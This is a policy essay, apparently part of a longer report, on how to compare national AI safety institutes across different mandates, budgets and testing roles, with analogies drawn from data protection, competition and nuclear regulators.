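A threshold is a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether an institute can test a frontier model within the developer's release schedule. Comparing institutes this way requires no exchange rate, and all institutes that pass are rated the same regardless of budget.

The threshold requires a finished test. The UK and US institutes met it in 2024, when they gave Anthropic their initial findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Both also tested GPT-5.5 in 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) links the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to national security, but these agreements are weaker evidence because they do not show that a test was finished. The other five core institutes are best marked "not confirmed".

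The open models give an idea of the speed required. UK AISI and CAISI released their Kimi K3 results seven days after the model came out, but they called the results preliminary, and the way they had to run the model limited them to a few cyber tests. CAISI's much broader report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's release and came out after 31 days. An institute working at that speed would barely finish within the American framework's 30 days, and the developer would have almost no time to fix any problems the institute found.

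Any institute could take a version of this test without a company's invitation by downloading the next major open model and publishing an assessment within 30 days. A pass would show that it has the staff, computing power and tests to do the work, but not that it could persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to share an unreleased model. The pass mark would need regular revision, because tests that are adequate for one generation of models may be too easy for the next.

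## Whether different mandates make the comparison meaningless

A pass mark for testing speed suits an institute whose job is to test models quickly. Japan's institute mainly writes guidance and Canada's mainly supports research, so a poor result may only mean that both do what their governments asked of them. A critic can extend this point to every comparison of the institutes:

1. A benchmark is fair only among bodies that do the same job.
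2. The national AI safety institutes do different jobs.
3. Gaps in their money or output therefore reflect their jobs and reveal nothing about their performance.

Different mandates are a good reason not to rank the institutes, but it still makes sense to compare the British and American budgets, because both governments have told their institutes to test AI models.

### How far the objection holds

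Governments can compare what they spend on AI safety institutes even if the institutes have different mandates. NATO members compare defence spending as a share of national income, although some have nuclear submarines and others have no coast. A finance ministry can check in the same way whether it spends unusually little on AI safety, provided it counts the same kinds of spending in each country. It is reasonable, however, to require a shared mandate when comparing performance. Dividing the Japanese institute's budget by the number of models it has evaluated, for example, would judge the institute on a small part of its work.

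The institutes do partly different jobs. The Seoul agreement left each government free to design its own institute, and how it should function is "very much up to the interpretation of each", according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. Their main tasks differ, as the table of tasks showed. But eight of the ten bodies test models at least as a minor task, and most members of the network claimed seven of the nine functions on CSIS's 2024 list. A new institute has an incentive to announce a broad remit, so the real overlap is probably smaller, but it is still large enough for some comparisons.

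The argument is weakest where it concludes that the budget gaps are meaningless because the institutes have different jobs. The UK and the US gave their institutes the same main task, yet the British budget is several times the American one. The critic could answer that the American government spreads the work more widely, since the National Security Agency runs the classified cyber tests. That is a fair correction, but it concerns where the US does its testing, and anyone with the agency's figures could add them to the American total and check whether the gap remains.

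An institute's budget can also shape its mandate. Araujo and colleagues placed the UK and US institutes "upstream" in evaluation, meaning that they develop tests, and Japan's "downstream", meaning that it uses them. They thought the EU and Canada might also end up downstream, given their resources, staff and access to the top companies. If this forecast is right, a modest mandate may be the result of a small budget. Explaining an institute's low output by its mandate would then leave out the budget decision, which a comparison should examine.

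### Ways to compare institutes with different jobs

One remedy is to compare only bodies that share a main task. The UK, the US and, once it is running, Australia would form one group, and South Korea, Canada and India another. Japan, Singapore, France and the EU would have no comparison group. Groups of three are also too small for the statistical methods that need 15 or more bodies.

The work differs widely even within these groups. Much of what the American center publishes is about open Chinese models, while the UK institute examines unreleased American ones. India's partners build tools against bias, which have little in common with a Canadian grant for basic research. The grouping also depends on judgment. South Korean law lists the institute's tasks without ranking them, so a reader who gave more weight to testing could reasonably move South Korea into the British group.

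Comparing task by task avoids this problem, because a body can appear in several comparisons. Japan's guidelines would be compared with American ones, and the two assessments of GLM-5.2 with each other. This is the most informative approach for outputs, but it does not work for costs because most institutes do not publish their spending on each task.

The ratio of British to American costs per evaluation post depends heavily on how much of each institute's budget goes to testing. If the whole budget does, the costs are $14.8 million and $2.5 million, a ratio of six to one. If testing takes a quarter of the British budget and three quarters of the American one, the costs are $3.7 million and $1.9 million, a ratio of two to one. If those shares are swapped, the ratio is almost 18 to one.

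Many expenses serve several tasks. The UK institute's Inspect software supports its own evaluations, its research and its cooperation with other countries. According to CSIS, Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute in 2024, described research, testing and guidance as a "virtuous" cycle in which each strengthens the others. If she was right, comparing institutes task by task leaves out part of what their money buys. It also can't show whether an institute has chosen the right mix of tasks.

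A government could instead judge each institute against its own mandate. On that basis, Japan's institute does well for revising its guides within six months, and testing few unreleased models doesn't count against it. The method is fair to institutes with unusual jobs, and parliaments and audit offices already judge many public bodies this way.

Judging each institute against its own mandate favours those with vague or modest mandates, which are easier to fulfil. A body charged with "surveying" AI safety can hardly fail. Governments can also rewrite a mandate, as the UK did with a written statement and the US with a press release, so an institute may appear to succeed because its government lowered the standard.

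Outsiders also need evidence that an institute has carried out its mandate, which they often lack. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when an AI company refuses the UK institute early access. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but he was not required to. Even if every institute fulfilled its mandate, a minister would not know whether the country had asked too little of its institute.

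The mandates themselves can still be compared, because a mandate is a policy choice. In the United States, for example, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that standards were "the focus that they should have" at the center, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. At another hearing in July, he said he wanted the center to attract experts for "the important work of testing and evaluation". The two statements are compatible, since good standards rely on testing, but a focus on standards would lead to different budgets and hiring than a focus on testing.

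The House bill to write the center into law, H.R. 9363, calls for a study of whether to move it out of NIST and whether it needs more authority. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with a duty to ensure safety. The broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the center license the private organisations that audit AI models, which would make it more like a regulator.

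The UK institute's mandate is also debatable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build a domestic industry of firms that test AI systems for others. They accept that this would go beyond its remit as a security research body and would need a conscious political decision. They also warn it against becoming a research funder, although it already runs the £27 million Alignment Project. A comparison limited to the institute's present tasks could not settle whether it should take on either role.

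Mandates are also hard to compare because there is no neutral standard for a good one. A country with no frontier developers and a small budget may be right to choose guidance over testing. A country may also assign work outside its institute's mandate to another agency, as the UK does with much of its AI assurance policy. Judging a mandate fairly therefore means looking at everything the government does about AI risk, which makes the comparison more about states than institutes.

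### The argument from division of labour

Members of the international network never promised to do the same things, which is another reason to expect unequal outputs. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, published by the UK government (2024), sets out the signatories' intention "to promote complementarity and interoperability in our technical methodologies and overall approaches" and to coordinate in order to "maximise efficiency". Complementary institutes fill each other's gaps, and interoperable ones can use each other's methods and results.

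One argument for a small institute to rely on British tests is that designing a test costs about the same in every country. A new cyber test that cost $2 million to build would take more than a quarter of the Canadian institute's annual budget of about $7 million but only about 2% of the British institute's.

If a model can break into a simulated company network in London, it can do so in Ottawa. A second test adds confidence but much less information than the first. Other governments can also read the result at almost no cost. The UK institute published its evaluation of Mythos in simulated cyberattacks in April 2026, as Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes, so countries without access to the model could use the findings.

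A small institute would therefore gain more by doing work that no one else will do, such as testing models in its own language or advising its own hospitals. Its low count of frontier evaluations would then be a sign of good judgment, and a benchmark that penalised the low count would encourage waste.

Several analysts have supported this reasoning. CSIS recommended that members consider each institute's comparative advantage, though in 2024 it thought it was too early to assign responsibilities. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about work by the nonprofit The Future Society, suggested that some institutes might focus on incident response and others on technical evaluations. It also raised the possibility of mutual recognition, in which members would accept each other's model tests.

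Companies would benefit too. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, warns that competing national standards could subject them to overlapping evaluations. It lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have set up institutes since the network began, so the potential for duplication is growing.

The Seoul Statement supports the argument less than the word "complementarity" suggests. The signatories applied the word to methods and approaches, and they assigned no tasks to anyone. The statement doesn't make the UK responsible for testing on behalf of Canada or Japan, so a small institute that stops testing because it expects the UK to do it is relying on an assumption about British policy.

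The most important results are also the hardest to share. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, wanted institutes to exchange some evaluation results, partly to keep those without access to models informed. They noted that companies might be less willing to let an institute test a model if others would see the findings, and that governments might withhold results that bear on national security. They thought methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among countries that already exchange intelligence. A published British report may leave out what a defence ministry most wants to know.

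Some results also do not carry over from one country to another. A model's ability to find software flaws hardly depends on where it is tested, but its safeguards vary with the language of the request, as the network found in its second joint test. A British test in English is therefore good evidence of a model's hacking skills but weak evidence of whether it refuses dangerous requests in Korean.

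When an institute produces few evaluations, an outsider may find it hard to tell whether it is sensibly dividing the work with other institutes or neglecting it. An institute's own account of which foreign results it uses, and what it does with the time it saves, would be better evidence than the number of evaluations. Japan's institute came closest to giving such an account in 2024, when it planned to use other institutes' work. An institute that tests little and cannot name the tests it relies on has a weaker case that it is dividing the work sensibly.

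### Depending on one country

The main argument against this arrangement is that when the UK loses access, everyone who relies on British tests loses them too. When the White House interrupted British access in September 2026, an institute that had given up its own testing would have had no British result and little ability to produce its own. *Safer together* warned in 2024 that overreliance on partners could be "highly costly" if political shifts or diplomatic tensions ended the cooperation.

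A second institute would not have solved the immediate problem. Anthropic told the UK that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, according to a letter from the institute's director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, so a well-funded Canadian or Japanese institute would also have been shut out. The June export controls went further. The American order, as quoted by RUSI, covered any foreign national, "whether inside or outside of the United States", so a foreign tester working in San Francisco would have lost access too.

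A second institute would have helped more when the UK paused its riskiest cyber evaluations that autumn. The pause was unrelated to access, and another capable institute could have continued testing open models. Duplication is useful in such a case, even if it looks wasteful in an ordinary year.

Work on the joint tests suggests that smaller members may find it hard to build such capacity within the network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what every member did in the three published tests. It distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the infrastructure it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to models. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running a model in any of the three.

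Kenya's role best shows both the promise and the limits of dividing the work. In the 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are risks that matter in Kenya. They also translated test data into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. But the reports credit the lead institute with running the Kenyan tasks, and the scoring used that institute's tools and framework. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the tools.

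Adan and colleagues conclude that access without control can reproduce dependency. Their evidence comes from documents, which cannot show whether an institute chose a smaller role or had to accept it, a limit they acknowledge for both countries. In the 12 African evaluation projects they also examined, participants who controlled only a test's design were never more than partly independent. This result is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their practical advice, which does not depend on that definition, is that joint tests should give each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work.

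The UK faces the same problem because it relies on technology developed abroad. In October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A country that relies on British tests therefore depends on both the British government and the government of the country where the models are developed.

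Research on middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the US or China, suggests a compromise that Chatham House calls "informed dependence". A country that aligns itself with a superpower should put the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending them, and keep enough technical capacity at home to monitor the arrangement. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly advises against both self-sufficiency and cutting valuable partnerships. Neither work is about relations between AI safety institutes, but the same reasoning applies to them. A small institute could use British results for most purposes, but it would need a few people who can rerun a published test on an open model to judge whether a foreign result was sound.

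### How comparisons are used in arguments about money

Supporters of larger institutes on both sides of the Atlantic, including companies that build AI models, use international comparisons. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others urged Congress to authorise the American institute. Their letter, quoted by CSIS, said that "other nations around the world are establishing their own AI Safety Institutes" and presented support for NIST's work as essential to American leadership. The companies were appealing to a fear of falling behind, which they could do without data on what the other institutes do.

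Later comparisons, including those by Transformer and the Associated Press, cite the budget gap with the UK. An opinion column in Mint contrasted the American center with the British institute, which it called the "world's best-funded agency" for testing advanced models. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that the center already has the right focus but needs more capacity.

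In FedScoop's account of the July 2026 hearing, Obernolte justified his $100 million figure by the work the American center would have to do, and the account doesn't mention the British budget. His is a sounder argument for a bigger budget than the ratio of the American budget to the British one, because it starts from the American center's tasks.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, makes the most precise use of the British example. He told Transformer that because the leading AI companies are American, it would be good for the US to be able to "do stuff that UK AISI does". Much of the objection about differing mandates doesn't apply to his comparison, because he compares capabilities rather than spending, and both institutes are supposed to test frontier models. He thinks the $20 million bill would only let the center do roughly what it does now, "a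 little bit better, and a little bit more".

Transformer itself doubts that the US can simply copy the British institute, partly because the two governments work differently. Some parts are easy to transfer, since the American center already uses Inspect and Congress could match the budget with a single appropriation. The UK institute's influence would be harder to reproduce because much of it depends on personal links. Transformer also argues that even British levels of funding might not give the center the authority it lacks. Congress could still achieve Bullock's goal by giving the center the same abilities through a different structure.

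British ministers use the comparison to show that the UK leads. In May 2024 the UK government described its institute as "the world's first" and the American, Japanese and Singaporean ones as similar to it. In April 2026, after the institute had evaluated Mythos, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she named France, Germany and Canada as partners. In September, the month the institute was shut out of Mythos 5.1, a spokesperson told ITPro that the UK was "a world leader in AI security".

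The technology trade body techUK made a similar case when it welcomed the extra £120 million for the institute as support for "one of Britain's most credible contributions to the international AI ecosystem".

The same funding gap is therefore used to argue for higher spending in both countries, in Washington as evidence that the US has fallen behind and in London as evidence of a lead worth protecting. A ratio of six or nine to one could mean that the British institute is overfunded, that the American one is underfunded, or that both budgets are sensible for different circumstances, but almost nobody in the debate argues for the first or the last. As Bullock and Obernolte both make clear, ministers who receive such a figure should ask which task its author wants the money to pay for.

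### How other fields compare bodies with unequal remits

People have compared national data protection, competition and nuclear safety authorities for years, although those in each field differ in size and remit. Each field has dealt with the differences in its own way.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published overviews of each regulator's budget and staff in 2021 and 2022. A large majority of the regulators reported that they did not have enough resources. The comparison has a firm legal basis because they all enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, which lists their tasks and obliges each government to provide the resources to carry them out.

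The remits are still unequal. The Hungarian and Slovenian authorities also oversee freedom of information, and Germany divides the work between a federal authority and those of its states. Ireland's authority takes the lead on many of the largest American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. The board's overviews mostly present national figures side by side without ranking them, so readers have to adjust for these differences themselves.

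Even a count of finished cases is open to argument. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, claimed that the Irish data protection authority had left 98% of its major cross-border cases unresolved, a figure the authority disputed. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which interviewed staff at the data protection authorities for a 2024 report, found that heavy loads of complaints left them little time for their own investigations. Counting closed complaints would therefore reward an authority for the work it had least freedom to choose. Asking regulators whether they have enough money is also unreliable, because they have a reason to say no.

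A survey like the board's would fill the many gaps in the budget figures for AI safety institutes, and could have each institute report running costs separately from grants. Governments would still have no shared legal duty to fund the institutes, whereas European data protection authorities can appeal to the regulation when a government underfunds them.

Competition authorities are rated in something much closer to a league table. Global Competition Review, a London trade publication, publishes an annual survey called Rating Enforcement that gives agencies up to five stars. The survey combines information from the agencies, such as budgets, staff, merger reviews, cartel cases and fines, with the opinions of lawyers and others who deal with them.

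The rating handles differing mandates by judging agencies only on a task they share. The US Federal Trade Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority also protect consumers, and the Dutch authority regulates energy and telecommunications, but the stars reflect only their competition work. Comparing AI institutes on testing alone takes the same approach and has the same problems. Staff who serve several functions are hard to divide between them, and an agency may be right to put its best people on work that isn't rated.

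William Kovacic, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has criticised ratings that reward visible activity. He compares them to judging an airline by its take-offs without counting its landings, since opening a big case is easier to notice than winning it or improving a market. He would give more credit to agencies that invest in skills and research, even though the benefits may appear only under a later head. The choice of raters is also a problem, because many of the lawyers who give opinions represent companies that the agencies investigate.

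A star rating of AI safety institutes would probably favour published evaluations of famous models over the maintenance of testing software. Its best-informed judges would probably be the AI companies, which benefit from institutes that are competent, quick and discreet.

Nuclear regulators review one another without producing a ranking. At a government's invitation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends a team of experienced regulators from other countries through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service, which began in 2006. The host first assesses itself. The visitors then spend a week or two interviewing staff, reading documents and observing inspections, and compare what they find with the IAEA's safety standards. They make a recommendation where the country falls short of a requirement and a suggestion where it could do better, and they record good practices for others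 to copy. A follow-up mission, usually a few years later, checks what has changed.

The missions have a core that applies to every country and further modules for particular activities. A country without nuclear power stations can ask for a review of how it regulates radiation sources in hospitals and industry. The reviewers judge every regulator against a common standard, but only on the work it is responsible for. EU law requires member states to invite an international peer review of their nuclear safety framework at least every ten years.

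The best-known criticism concerns Japan. A 2007 mission found that the country had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety, and suggested clarifying the roles of its two main safety bodies. After the Fukushima accident four years later, a commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the regulators had fallen under the influence of the industry they supervised. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that also promoted nuclear power. A review of laws and procedures can miss whether a regulator would act against a powerful company, and a government can ignore the recommendations because they are not binding.

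Of the three methods, the nuclear one most directly addresses the objection that mandates differ. A similar review for AI safety institutes might have a core on the competence to run and repeat a test, with modules on guidance, research grants and enforcement. Japan's institute could then get a full review of its guidance and only a basic one of its testing. The review could also cover independence from developers, the question that mattered most in Japan.

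IAEA-style reviews of the AI institutes would be difficult because the institutes have agreed only on early practices for automated evaluations and a list of open questions, whereas IAEA reviewers work from requirements that member states have developed over decades. Reviewers would also need to see confidential work on unreleased models, and after September 2026 neither the developers nor the American government is likely to allow that readily. A first round could avoid the confidentiality problem by reviewing how each institute tests an open model.
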